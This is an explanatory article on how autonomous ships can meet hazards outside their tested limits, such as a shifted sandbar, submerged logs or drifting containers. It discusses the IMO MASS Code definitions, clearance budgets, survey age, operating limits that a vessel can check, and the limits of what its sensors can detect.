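# Rare hazards in autonomous navigation: how vessels can recognise shifting channels, submerged debris and other cases outside their tested limits

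## What the terms mean and why rare hazards fall outside tested limits

An autonomous surface vessel is a ship or boat that can navigate for part or all of a voyage without a person steering it. Software determines the vessel's position, follows a route on a chart, tracks traffic and obstacles, and sets course and speed. Before such a vessel goes into service, its designers describe the conditions it can handle, test it in a sample of those conditions and submit the results to a maritime authority. But rivers and tides keep moving sand, and floods keep carrying trees downstream, so the vessel may later meet something that nobody described or tested. The hardest case is a *tail event*, which has severe consequences but is so rare that ordinary operation and testing yield few or no examples of it.

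### A sandbar that has moved

Suppose a small autonomous cargo vessel is entering an estuary along a charted channel. (Every figure in this example, and in the examples after it, is an invention.) The chart shows 4.0 metres in the channel. This *charted depth* is the distance from a fixed reference level, the chart datum, down to the bottom as surveyors last measured it. Hydrographic offices usually place the datum near the lowest tide, so on most days there is more water than the chart shows. The *water level* is the height of the surface above the datum at a given moment, here 1.5 metres. The vessel's *draught*, the vertical distance from the waterline to the lowest point of the hull, is 3.0 metres. What keeps the hull off the sand is the *under-keel clearance*, the vertical distance between that lowest point and the bottom:

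under-keel clearance = charted depth + water level − draught = 4.0 + 1.5 − 3.0 = 2.5 metres

(The example leaves out squat, which makes a ship sit a little lower under way than at rest.) The operator wants at least 1.0 metre of clearance, so the passage looks comfortable.

To calculate that figure, the software takes the vessel's position from a satellite receiver, looks up the charted depth there and along the route ahead, adds the water level from a tide prediction or a gauge, and subtracts the draught. Radar and cameras detect other vessels, buoys and the shoreline. The planner, the program that computes course and speed, treats any spot with less than 1.0 metre of predicted clearance as land and finds a path through the remaining water.

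Since the survey, currents have pushed a sandbar across the channel, and its crest now lies 1.2 metres below the datum. The water over it is 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 metres deep. The true clearance is minus 0.3 metres, so the vessel will strike the bar while its display still shows 2.5 metres of clearance.

No instrument has failed, and the position, tide and arithmetic are all correct. Radar and cameras cover only what is above the surface. The echo sounder measures depth only directly beneath the hull, so it may give almost no warning of a steep-sided bar. Forward-looking sonar, which maps the bottom and objects in the water ahead, might have given more warning, but this vessel doesn't have it.

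### The vocabulary of the MASS Code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Chapter 4 defines most of the terms that designers and authorities need for a case like this one.

| Term | The IMO's definition, condensed | On the example vessel |
|---|---|---|
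| Operational envelope (OE) | The description of the ship's operational capabilities and limitations | Water at least 4.0 metres deep, current no faster than 2 metres per second, and so on |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The design range in which a system can operate as intended, including internal events (a component failure, say) and external factors such as geography | For the camera system, visibility of at least 1 kilometre |
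| Normal operation | Operation within the envelope | Any passage that keeps to the limits above |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope | Stopped and holding position |
| Unsafe state | Outside the envelope but not in a fallback state, due to degraded performance; or exceeding capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident | Arguably, the crossing of the bar |

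The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, and the Maritime Safety Committee is due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan an experience-building phase, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The IMO convenes that meeting in its circular *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). A mandatory version should be drafted in 2028, be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to the timetable in MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

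The IMO wrote the Code for cargo ships that come under SOLAS, the main safety-of-life convention. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes these as large, internationally trading ships. The Code excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. For autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, the IMO only invites governments to apply it as far as practicable, so many river barges and survey boats will not be formally bound by it. The Code's definitions still work for these vessels because none depends on a ship's size or trade.

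The envelope applies to the whole ship and a design domain to a single system or function on it, and either can be exceeded without the other. Suppose fog cuts visibility to 300 metres, which puts the camera system outside its domain. If radar alone is enough for a safe passage at reduced speed, and the envelope allows for that, the ship is still in normal operation, in what the IMO calls a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and should go to a fallback state. The IMO also wants contingency plans for deviations beyond the predefined fallback state.

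Every step in that sequence starts with a detection, such as a visibility reading or a fault signal from the radar. The IMO asks that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is operating within its design domain. Engineers call a component that does this a *runtime monitor*. It checks during operation whether the system's assumptions still hold.

The envelope requires 4.0 metres of water, but the water over the sandbar is only 2.7 metres deep, so the vessel leaves its envelope as it crosses the bar's edge. Because the vessel does not detect this, nothing triggers the fallback response, and it holds course and speed. The IMO's list of alerts that a ship should raise includes one for entering a fallback state and one for recognising the need to enter it, but neither can go off here, so the people in charge get no warning. Someone watching from a *remote operations centre*, a place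 away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, would see 2.5 metres of clearance on the display. The IMO also requires a human master to approve the voyage plan, but the master would have worked from the same chart.

This vessel is probably in an unsafe state, though the definition fits it awkwardly. The first half of the definition concerns a system outside its envelope and not in a fallback state "due to degraded performance (e.g. faults or failures)", but nothing on this vessel is faulty. The second half fits better, because it covers a system exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident if nobody corrects it, and this vessel is drawing 3.0 metres in 2.7 metres of water. A reader who applied the words about faults to the whole definition would have to conclude that the vessel is not in an unsafe state, which seems odd when it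 is about to run aground.

The wording of the limit also matters. Suppose the operator had written "charted depth of at least 3.5 metres" into the envelope instead of a minimum actual depth. The chart shows 4.0 metres, so the vessel would meet the condition even as it ran onto the sand, and the grounding would by definition happen in normal operation. The IMO's template for describing an envelope gives water depth as an example of an environmental limitation but leaves the designer to decide whether that means charted or actual depth. This choice also affects what the vessel monitors, because the IMO's navigation chapter calls for the navigation system to monitor the information necessary for safe navigation "based on the OE". If the designer leaves a quantity out of the envelope, it may well go unmonitored by any part of the system.

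### Three ways of being outside

The sandbar is one of at least three ways a vessel can end up outside the conditions its designers described and tested. Each requires different checks.

Conditions can exceed the declared limits. For example, a river in flood may run at 3.5 metres per second when the envelope allows a current of only 2. If the limit is a number and the vessel measures the same quantity, it can detect the breach by comparing the two.

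Sensor input can also be *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that it differs from the data on which developers trained or calibrated the system in a way that may make the outputs unreliable. Many obstacle detectors are learned systems, which engineers fit to a large collection of labelled images instead of writing the recognition rules by hand. Such a detector produces an output for any image. If its developers trained it on boats, buoys and birds, and the camera picks up a mat of uprooted reeds with a refrigerator lodged in it, the output might be "boat" or nothing, and the confidence score might be high in either case. This can happen on a calm day with a slack current, when the vessel is within every declared limit. Most methods of flagging OOD input compare it with the training data or use the detector's own signs of uncertainty.

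In the remaining case, as with the moved bar, the world has changed but the input still looks ordinary. The camera image, radar picture and tide reading could all have come from the day of the sea trial. The mismatch is between the stored chart and the riverbed, so detecting it takes a measurement of the bottom. If the echo sounder measures 4.6 metres of water where chart and tide together predict 5.5, the difference of 0.9 metres (which engineers call a *residual*) suggests that the chart is out of date. This clue is useful only if it comes early enough and a system on board computes it.

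The same hazard can belong to more than one of these groups, depending on the equipment on board and the wording of the envelope. For a vessel with only cameras and radar, a waterlogged trunk drifting a metre below the surface belongs with the moved bar, since the picture shows plain brown water and the chart does not show logs. If the vessel has a forward-looking sonar, the same trunk may become a case of unfamiliar input, because it returns an echo of a kind that the developers had no recordings of. If the operator's envelope rules out rivers carrying heavy debris, the trunk is also a sign that the vessel has crossed a declared limit.

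The unfamiliar floating object can involve a similar shift. A steel drum floating upright may look so much like a mooring buoy that the detector labels it "buoy". Because the image is very close to the detector's training data, a monitor that looks for unusual images will not flag it, even though the label is wrong.

A flood creates several hazards at once. The current exceeds the vessel's limit, the debris is unlike anything in the training images, and over several days the water moves sand from one part of the riverbed to another. A limit on current protects the vessel during the flood, but not from the changes to the riverbed that remain afterwards. An operator may properly keep the vessel in port until the current is back below 2 metres per second, then send it out, within every declared limit, over a riverbed that no longer matches the chart.

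### Why testing misses these hazards

Rare hazards fall outside tested limits partly because a trial can easily end without meeting one. Suppose that a vessel on some river meets, on average, one trunk big enough to hole it in every 20,000 hours under way, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that a 500-hour trial contains no such encounter is e^(−500/20,000), or about 97.5 percent. Out of forty such trials, about thirty-nine would finish without an encounter, and the other would most likely have only one, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Even a 20,000-hour trial would have a 37 percent chance of containing none.

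Longer trials help with rare hazards but do little about hazards that change over time. Suppose that in April the bar lies 200 metres from the channel and is moving towards it at 60 metres a month. The vessel makes a hundred clean passages that month, all of them valid results. A little over three months later the bar reaches the channel, and the April passages are good evidence only about the riverbed as it was then. Making a thousand passages in April would not have helped. The IMO tells operators to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment when a change in the initial assumptions alters the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes its characteristics. Operators can do this only after someone finds out that the bar has moved.

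With poor observability, the hazard may have been present during the trial but gone undetected. If a trunk passes 40 centimetres under the keel and no sensor registers it, the log records an uneventful run. The test data then include a hazardous encounter labelled "no hazard", so the team will underestimate how common trunks are. If developers later train a detector on the recordings, it will learn to treat any faint trace of the trunk as empty water. A moved bar can also go unrecorded if the vessel crosses it at high tide.

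The same obstacles hinder the response. In the Code, the IMO describes fallback states as responses to failures or conditions "identified at the design stage". It also wants test plans to consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, which would include a chart that shows the bottom incorrectly. A tester could load a false chart and watch what the vessel does, but only if someone thought of false charts when writing the plan. If a hazard is rare, recent or invisible, there may be nothing in the record to suggest such a test.

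### "Rare" and "out-of-distribution" are different properties

"Rare" describes how often something happens on a given stretch of water, while "out-of-distribution" describes how an input compares with a particular collection of data. Engineers sometimes use the terms interchangeably, and both apply to the reeds with the refrigerator, but either can apply without the other.

If a vessel's developers gathered all their images between May and August, the glare of low sun off the water from November on will be out-of-distribution for its detector, even though it occurs on every clear afternoon and need not be dangerous. Conversely, developers who worry about capsized dinghies might stage or simulate several thousand images of them. Capsized dinghies would still be rare on the river, but one would now be a familiar input for the detector, assuming the images resemble the real thing, which is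 a large assumption. The moved bar is also rare without being out-of-distribution, at least in a channel that seldom shifts, and it is dangerous because the input is familiar.

The two properties also change for different reasons. Developers can make an out-of-distribution input familiar by adding data and retraining, but this does not change how dangerous the river is. A single wet winter can make floating trunks common on a river where they used to be rare, without changing the training set. A tail event has severe consequences by definition, whereas an out-of-distribution input may be harmless, such as a repainted ferry.

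This difference determines what an alarm is useful for. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can catch tail events that look unusual on camera, but it will miss the bar and, on most vessels, the trunk. It will also flag the ferry and the winter sun, so a vessel that stops for every such alarm will often stop when it is safe to continue.

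## Setting operating limits when the riverbed and the debris are uncertain

A limit such as "water at least 4.0 metres deep" is only as reliable as the depth figure the vessel compares with it. If that figure comes from a chart, the designer also has to decide how old the chart's survey may be, which depends on how fast the bottom moves. A survey may stay accurate for decades over rock but can go out of date within days at the mouth of the Mississippi.

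### How channels move

A current carries fine grains in suspension and rolls or bounces coarser sand along the bed. Both kinds of transport increase steeply with water speed, so a river may move much of its yearly sediment during a few weeks of flood. The bed deepens (scour) where the water speeds up and picks up more sand than it drops, as on the outside of a bend or around a bridge pier. It rises (shoaling) where the water slows and sand settles, for instance where the river widens or meets the sea.

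Much of the sand on the bed travels in dunes. The current pushes grains up the upstream slope of a dune and they tumble down the other side, so the whole dune creeps downstream. A passing dune temporarily reduces the depth at each spot it crosses. Bars are larger deposits that usually move more slowly, and one can obstruct a channel for a season or longer.

Dune height depends on the flow, but responds with a delay. *Bedform Analysis for select flows in the Mississippi River at Vicksburg, Mississippi*, by Wren, McAlpin and colleagues, uses sonar surveys that the US Army Corps of Engineers made of about one square kilometre of riverbed during the 2011 flood. Over five surveys between 15 May and 3 June, the flow fell from 64,600 cubic metres per second, near its peak, to 46,500. It fell by 12 percent between the first and third surveys, but the dunes hardly changed in height until after the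 third, when they gradually shrank. The median dune near the east bank was less than 2 metres high, and dunes in the middle of the river were larger. Dunes could differ at similar flows, depending on how long before or after the peak they were surveyed. The US Geological Survey's *Measurement of bedform migration rates on the Lower Missouri River* (2016) reports that higher flows there often, but not always, bring larger and faster-moving dunes. A river gauge reading is therefore a weak guide to the shape of the bed unless the vessel also has a record of the flow over the past few weeks.

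The delay is dangerous because the water can fall faster than the bed. High flows tend to pile up sand at crossings, the shallow stretches where the deep channel swings from one bank to the other. While the river is high, there is plenty of water over the sand. After the peak, the current starts to cut the crossing down again, but usually more slowly than the surface drops. The shallowest water may therefore come well after the flood, when the gauge reading is back to normal.

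Southwest Pass, the deep-draught entrance to the Mississippi from the Gulf of Mexico, is probably watched as closely as any channel of its kind. *Southwest Pass Sedimentation and Dredging Data Analysis* (2021) combines depth surveys by the US Army Corps of Engineers with records from its dredgers. Between 27 February and 17 March 2018 the channel bed gained 3.7 million cubic metres of sediment, about 200,000 cubic metres a day, and would have gained more if dredging had not already begun. Managers can use the flow upstream to predict such an episode only about 14 days ahead.

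Dredging doesn't always keep up with new sediment. A single dredger removed about 550,000 cubic metres near the upper end of the pass between 18 February and 10 March 2019, but the volume of sediment above the channel's authorised depth still grew from 745,000 cubic metres on 10 January to 1.29 million on 10 March. A chart that is accurate when a freshly dredged channel is surveyed may overstate the depth a month later.

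The Corps surveys the pass almost daily and uploaded more than 6,500 surveys between January 2015 and December 2019. The pass has 13 reaches, so if each upload covers one reach, the Corps surveys each reach every three to four days on average. Most of these surveys use a single-beam echo sounder along lines across the channel, typically 152 metres apart. Software estimates the depth between the lines, so a survey can miss a narrow shoal there.

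A coastal storm can change the bed as much in less than a week as a river flood does in a month. Oregon Inlet in North Carolina is the main route to the ocean for fishing boats from the northern Outer Banks. Congress authorised a channel 14 feet (4.3 metres) deep there in 1950, according to the National Park Service's *Oregon Inlet Navigation*. In May 2022 a five-day storm left part of the marked channel with 2 to 3 feet (0.6 to 0.9 metres) of water, according to the Corps in Coastal Review's *Recent shoaling highlights shallow draft navigation woes* (2022). The bed may have risen by less than the difference between those depths, because 14 feet is the depth to which the Corps may dredge, and the channel may already have been shallower before the storm. *Oregon Inlet Navigational Aids*, an older US government paper, describes weekly surveys. At that interval, a vessel could have relied on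 a depth from before the storm for up to seven days.

Less busy waters get far less attention. The Corps' *CHANNEL REPORT LESS 400 FT WIDE* (2016), last updated on 27 October 2016, lists stretches with an authorised depth of 12 feet. At the Bogue Inlet crossing, the shallowest sounding was 9.1 feet, from surveys in September. On another stretch it was 4.6 feet, from a survey that was already six months old. An operator who took the authorised depth for the actual depth there would have been wrong by more than 7 feet, and the report did not show whether the stretch had become shallower since the survey.

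### Debris, and how often a vessel might hit it

Logs enter rivers when floods undercut wooded banks, when slopes collapse and when timber breaks loose from rafts. Some float for weeks, absorbing water until only a few centimetres show above the surface. Storms add pieces of docks, roofs and small boats. There appears to be no worldwide count of logs or storm debris, and a local count would soon be out of date because one flood can change the amount manyfold.

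Lost shipping containers are the exception, because the industry surveys its own losses. The World Shipping Council (2026) estimates that 1,478 of about 280 million containers carried in 2025 went overboard, up from 576 lost the year before. It extrapolated from the losses of members who operate about 90 percent of the world's container capacity. Ships and salvors recovered 128 containers. One vessel lost 640 of the 2025 total, and in December 2020 the *One Apus* lost more than 1,800 in a single accident in the Pacific. Yearly totals are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many containers will go overboard next year, and especially where.

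Nobody seems to know what share of containers lost overboard stays afloat. *Containers overboard*, a page from Australia's maritime safety regulator, AMSA, states that most general purpose containers sink quickly but some drift for hundreds of kilometres. It gives no percentage. The marine insurer Gard's *What happens to containers lost overboard?* (2021) gives three months as a conservative average for how long they float, but adds that boxes from the largest ships often sink almost at once. The two statements can both be true only if a minority float for a very long time. One container took 15 months to drift from the Caribbean to Spain.

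Gard also argues that a container either floats with part of it showing or sinks, and does not hover below the surface as is commonly believed. An object less dense than water rises until part of it shows, while a denser one sinks, faster and faster as the pressure squeezes out the remaining air. A fully loaded 20-foot container floats with about 45 centimetres showing until water gets in. This reasoning assumes that the water has uniform density and the object floats freely. In an estuary, where fresh water lies over salt water, a trunk of intermediate density can rest at the boundary between them. A trunk can also hang at a slant with its heavy root end dragging on the bottom. A vessel in a river mouth may therefore meet a log a metre below the surface, whereas a container in mid-ocean would be at that depth only while sinking.

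A count of objects is not a rate of strikes. To get from one to the other, a designer needs to know how densely the objects lie on the water and how much water the vessel sweeps through:

strikes per hour = objects per square kilometre × width of the vessel's path (km) × speed (km/h)

In a hypothetical river with one dangerous trunk per 2,000 square kilometres of water, a vessel 10 metres wide moving at 10 kilometres per hour would hit 0.0005 × 0.010 × 10 = 0.00005 trunks per hour, or one every 20,000 hours on average. If a flood puts a hundred times as many trunks in the water, the interval falls to 200 hours. The formula assumes that the trunks are scattered at random and that the vessel never avoids one. Real debris gathers in the fast part of the current, which is often in the deep channel that vessels use, so the true strike rate may be higher.

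The same calculation for containers can use real numbers, though it is still very rough. If 1,478 a year float for three months each, about 370 are afloat at any time. If they were spread evenly over some 360 million square kilometres of ocean, a vessel 10 metres wide travelling at 20 kilometres per hour would hit one about every five million hours. In practice, the risk is concentrated along the drift path of a recent accident, so a report of a particular loss is more useful to a vessel than the annual total. Since 1 January 2026, amendments to SOLAS have required ships to report all containers they lose or see drifting.

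Reports of actual strikes have the opposite defect, as they usually lack a reliable denominator. *IMOCA 60s, UFOs and Class 40s* (Schmidt, 2016) recounts a 14-boat race from New York to France in which several skippers reported hitting floating objects within the first days and turned back to Rhode Island for repairs. These reports show that such collisions happen, but they give no usable rate for a cargo vessel, because the boats were fast yachts with deep foils and boards under the hull, and nobody identified what they had hit.

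### What charts, notices and pilots add

Electronic charts include reliability ratings. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards for charts, defines six *zones of confidence*: A1, A2, B, C, D, and U for unassessed areas. Categories A1 to C each have a depth accuracy that should hold 95 percent of the time: 0.5 metres plus 1 percent of the depth for A1, 1 metre plus 2 percent for A2 and B, and 2 metres plus 5 percent for C. D is worse than C. A2 and B differ mainly in coverage. Unlike an A2 survey, a B survey has not searched the whole bottom for significant features, so it may have missed a rock or a wreck between survey lines.

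A hydrographic office can downgrade an area where it knows the bottom moves, but the category has no expiry date, so a vessel also needs the survey date. The IHO's newer family of data standards, S-100, makes both easier for software to use. Its chart standard, S-101, has separate fields for the survey dates, whether the survey covered the whole bottom and how likely the bottom is to change. Other standards in the family cover dense depth grids, water levels and navigational warnings. A planning program can overlay these products and calculate clearance from them directly.

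Better formats do not produce better surveys, however. Zimmerman says in *S-100 Requires Real-Time Underwater Perception Where Data is Lacking* that only about 50 percent of coastal waters have been surveyed to modern standards, mostly in the main shipping channels. The figure deserves some caution because he gives no source and runs FarSounder, which makes forward-looking sonar. His underlying point is still hard to dispute, because the new standards can record that a survey is forty years old, but someone still has to carry out a new one.

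Between chart editions, hydrographic offices and coast guards publish notices to mariners, which list changes such as new wrecks, moved buoys and reported shoals. At Oregon Inlet, the Army Corps of Engineers also put its survey maps on a website. *Oregon Inlet Navigational Aids* estimates that weekly updates to the electronic chart would cost about $25,000 a year. It proposes at most 18 to 20 surveys a year because the winter trawl fishery, which runs from mid-November through March, needs them most. An operator of autonomous vessels could likewise pay for surveys in the months when its vessels sail.

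Pilots can judge what is safe this week, which a chart cannot show. At Southwest Pass, the local pilots' associations set a maximum draught whenever the channel shoals. They did so on 29 days in fiscal year 2017 and on 205 days in 2019. An autonomous vessel can use this limit easily, because the pilots have already combined the surveys with their own knowledge of the channel into one number that software can compare with the vessel's draught. The operator has to arrange a feed that delivers the limit to the vessel and decide what the vessel does if the feed stops.

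### What the MASS Code asks for

In chapter 7 of the Code, the IMO asks for a risk assessment to ensure that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. Assessors may examine the whole ship or single functions, but if they examine functions separately, they must also consider the effects on the others. They should address the hazards "associated with the intended OE", including loss of function, cyber incidents, software failure and fire, as well as random, systematic and systemic hazards within the envelope. Protective measures should cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. A flood, for example, can make the chart wrong, cover a sonar head with weed and push the vessel off its track within the same hour. The IMO asks for independent layers of protection against such events, including fallback states, with more layers for greater risks. Where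 a hazard can be designed out, the designer should do that first.

Sections 8.1 to 8.3 cover the setting in which the ship works. An autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so its designers can't assume that others will keep clear of it. The envelope should show the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, "including all reasonably foreseeable degraded states". It covers the ship's functions and uses, the geographic area, the connectivity and traffic there, environmental limits, limits for each mode of operation, the division of work between people and machines, and anything else that significantly affects operations. It must also include the design domain of every relevant system, which should follow from a risk assessment and state limits such as geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height.

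These provisions leave the designer to set the numbers, including the acceptable probability of grounding and the maximum age of a survey. The IMO wants the concept of operations re-evaluated after "hardware, software, operational or management changes" to the ship or its remote operations centre, which do not include a new sandbar. The separate requirement to repeat a risk assessment when its initial assumptions change may well cover the sandbar, but only if the designer recorded the state of the bed as an assumption. Kasimatis writes in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, that hazard identification and operational limits become central to the case for approval, and that flag states will continue to assess projects one by one. In practice, someone must therefore propose a limit and justify it with calculations.

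### A clearance budget

Take a vessel about to cross a shallow stretch of river. (All the figures are invented.) This budget adds squat, the sinkage under way that the earlier example left out:

under-keel clearance = charted depth + water level − draught − squat = 6.0 + 0.8 − 5.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 metres

Some of these terms are uncertain. In this example, the standard deviation, or typical size of an error, is 0.1 metres for the water level, 0.2 for the survey and 0.2 for any change in the bed since the survey. If the errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up, so the standard deviation of the clearance is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 metres. The hull touches bottom if the combined error uses up all 0.9 metres of clearance, which is three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of that is about 0.1 percent, or one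 passage in 740.

After a flood, the chart and the gauge show the same figures as before, but the designer is much less sure of the bed and raises that term to 0.6 metres. The total becomes √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.64 metres. The 0.9 metres of clearance is then only 1.4 standard deviations, and the chance of touching bottom rises to about 8 percent. The display would show 0.9 metres in both cases, so a limit on predicted clearance alone would not separate an acceptable passage from a reckless one.

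The survey term also needs checking. Its standard deviation of 0.2 metres means an error of up to about 0.4 metres in 95 cases out of 100, which is stricter than the IHO's best category. The results below use the IHO category limits in the same budget, with a quiet bed.

| Zone of confidence | Depth accuracy at 6.0 metres (95 percent) | Chance of touching |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.56 metres | about 0.6 percent |
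| A2 or B | 1.12 metres | about 7 percent |
| C | 2.30 metres | about 22 percent |

The true chances are probably lower, because the category gives the worst accuracy a survey may have and hydrographic offices tend to chart the shallower soundings. Still, with a category B chart, the designer can't claim the 0.1 percent without better depth data for that stretch.

### Why the tail may be fatter

A normal model treats a rise and a fall of the bed as equally likely, which is wrong at a crossing after a flood. If the bed there has risen by an average of 0.3 metres and the spread is still 0.64 metres, the chance of touching the bed is 17 percent instead of 8.

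Large changes also tend to happen suddenly. Suppose that the bed behaves as in the quiet case on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a bar has moved in and raised it by 1.5 metres. The true chance of touching bottom on a random day is then about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it from the one bad day. A bell curve fitted with exactly the right mean and standard deviation would give an estimate of 0.4 percent, and records that happen to contain no bad day would give 0.1 percent.

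Oregon Inlet gives some idea of how far off the model can be. If the channel was at its authorised 14 feet before the storm, the bed rose by at least 3.3 metres. A normal model with a bed term of 0.6 metres would give that rise a probability of roughly one in a hundred million. Perhaps a third of the depth had already been lost before the storm, but even a 2-metre rise would be about a one-in-2,300 event under the model, and nobody familiar with the inlet would call a five-day storm that rare.

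The figures so far are also for a single spot. A passage may cross twenty such spots, each with its own dune. If their errors were independent, a 0.1 percent chance at each spot would become 2.7 percent for the passage, and the 8 percent after a flood would become 81 percent. If all the spots instead shared one error, such as a faulty gauge, the figure for the passage would be the same as for a single spot. Real rivers lie between these extremes, and the designer has to estimate how much of the error is shared between spots.

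The budget is still useful because it shows which term dominates and how much an action helps, and those conclusions are fairly robust. But it would be a mistake to present "0.1 percent" to an authority as a measurement.

### Turning hazards into conditions that a vessel can check

Because a vessel cannot check a condition such as "no recent shoaling", the operator can limit the age of the survey instead. In this example, the uncertainty about the bed grows with the square root of time, as it does when many small changes accumulate at random, and its standard deviation in metres is 0.05 × √days. After 16 days it equals the 0.2 metres of the quiet case. If the operator accepts a 1 percent chance of touching at each spot, the 0.9 metres of clearance allows a total standard deviation of 0.39 metres, which leaves 0.32 for the bed. The uncertainty about the bed reaches that figure when the survey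 is 40 days old. If the standard deviation grows three times as fast during a flood, the age limit falls to about 4 days. A bar that advances steadily in one direction would need a stricter rule, because its changes add up instead of partly cancelling.

Speed is the one term in the budget that the vessel can change immediately. Squat grows roughly with the square of speed through the water, so halving the speed reduces squat from 0.3 metres to less than 0.1. In the flood case, this lowers the chance of touching the riverbed from 8 percent to about 4. A slower vessel also hits a log with much less energy, though it may steer poorly in a strong current.

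The example vessel might operate under the following checkable conditions. The limits are invented, and each would need its own justification on a real river.

| Condition | Source of the reading | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survey age | Date in the chart or survey file | 40 days, or 4 days during and after a flood |
| Chart quality | Zone of confidence, coverage field | A1, or a newer survey of the whole channel |
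| River stage | Nearest gauge | Between 2 and 7 metres |
| Time since the last flood | Gauge record | 30 days after the peak, or a new survey |
| Local draught limit | Pilots or port authority | Own draught at or below it |
| Reported debris | Navigational warnings | None reported on the route in the past 7 days |
| Speed through the water | Speed log | 5 knots wherever predicted clearance is below 1 metre |

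The upper limit on river stage mainly guards against debris and strong currents, and the lower limit guards against shallow water. Neither covers the weeks after a flood, so the table also needs the gauge record. A missing reading should count as a breach of the limits. Otherwise, if a flood swept the gauge away, the vessel would still be allowed to sail in dangerous conditions.

Each of these conditions is a proxy for depth, which only a measurement under way can confirm. They can allow a voyage when the water is too shallow or stop one when it is deep enough, so an operator will lose some safe days to them. At Southwest Pass, where the pilots restricted draught on 205 days in one year, a rule that stopped the vessel during restrictions would have kept it idle for more than half the year, while a rule that reduced its cargo to meet the draught limit would have kept it working.

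### Can the list of hazards ever be complete?

A table like this one starts from a list of hazards, and safety engineers disagree about how far such a list can be relied on. The moved sandbar is a good argument for listing hazards exhaustively. Anyone who knows rivers expects sandbars to move, so any competent list would include this hazard, even though the bar's current position is unknown. Once a hazard is listed, engineers can give it a limit, a sensor and a test, and an authority can check that all three exist. Analysts can also identify hazards without relying on past accidents. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the methods the IMO points to, they take each command that a controller can give and ask when it would be unsafe. This would identify "The planner orders full speed while the actual depth is less than the depth it assumes" even if nobody had thought of sandbars.

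The opposing argument is that hazards combine in more ways than any team can list. Coastal Review reports that in May 2022 the Coast Guard announced it had marked a new channel at Hatteras Inlet because the old one had shoaled beyond recovery. An autonomous vessel arriving with a chart from the week before could find the buoys several hundred metres from their charted positions. If its software used buoys to check the satellite receiver, it might treat the receiver as faulty, correct its position to fit the chart and steer for the old channel. The vessel would then run aground even if the team had listed shoaling, moved buoys and receiver faults, with a sensible response to each. The IMO acknowledges something similar in its definition of systemic failure, which includes "unforeseen interactions or dependencies" among the parts of a system. Assessors can look for such interactions but cannot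 certify that they have found them all.

The two positions lead to different limits. If the list of hazards is complete, the designer can set each limit close to the point where its hazard becomes dangerous, and can allow anything that no limit forbids. If the list is incomplete, it is safer to allow only conditions for which there is positive evidence of safety, and to add limits that hold whatever the cause. One such limit is a minimum measured clearance, which works equally well against a sandbar, a sunken container and a mistake in the draught. Another is a rule that the vessel must slow down whenever two independent sources disagree about depth or position, which would have helped at the re-marked inlet. The drawback of such rules is that they also slow or stop the vessel for disagreements that turn out to be harmless.

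The case against closure seems stronger for rivers and inlets, where the bed and the debris change between assessments. Listing hazards is still useful, since most of the limits in the table come from hazards that any pilot could name. But permission to operate should also end when the evidence behind it is out of date. The example vessel should lose its permission to use the channel on the fortieth day after the survey, even if the river has been quiet and nobody can think of a reason why the bed should have moved.

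## Seeing a shoal or submerged object in time to stop

A sandbar is less likely to have moved if the survey is recent, but it still may have, and surveys don't show drifting tree trunks. A vessel under way therefore depends on its own sensors to detect these hazards while it still has room to stop. The detection distance varies with the sensor, the water and the hazard, and it limits the vessel's safe speed.

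### What shows above the water

Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) use radio waves or light, and water absorbs or reflects both. A camera may show the bottom through a few metres of clear water beside the boat, but in a silty river it can show only the top few centimetres. A camera detector can find only objects that break or disturb the surface, however well it scores on benchmark images.

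Floating objects are also hard to detect when little of them shows. A log with 5 centimetres above the water is hidden by any wave taller than that, and waves return radar echoes of their own. *High-Resolution Water Sampling via a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vehicle* (2025) describes a small boat with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. In indoor and outdoor tests, the camera reliably detected objects 0.5 to 10 metres away, and the paper describes it as well suited to detecting partly submerged ones. Ten metres may be enough to stop a boat moving at walking pace, but a cargo vessel needs far more.

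A submerged hazard may still leave a mark on the surface. Water speeds up over a bar because it has less depth there, and this often raises a line of ripples. In *Life on the Mississippi* (1883), Mark Twain describes how he learned to read such signs as an apprentice steamboat pilot. His teacher, Horace Bixby, shows him a slanting line on the water above a steep-sided bar, or bluff reef. Later, alone at the wheel, Twain sees a similar line across the bow. He turns away, but the line is still ahead of him, and he nearly runs the boat into the woods on the far bank before Bixby orders the engines astern. The wind had made the line, and there was no bluff reef within miles. Bixby calls this pattern a wind reef and admits that he can tell the two apart but cannot explain how.

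Software could at least use one cue from the story. Twain's reef followed the boat as it turned, whereas a bar stays at one position on the chart. A vessel with a satellite receiver can check whether a line of ripples keeps its position for a few minutes and whether it persists when the wind drops. Ripples are a fair reason to slow down. A vessel should not speed up just because the water is smooth, since the water may still be shallow. At slack tide there is no current over a bar to raise ripples.

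### Looking down and looking sideways

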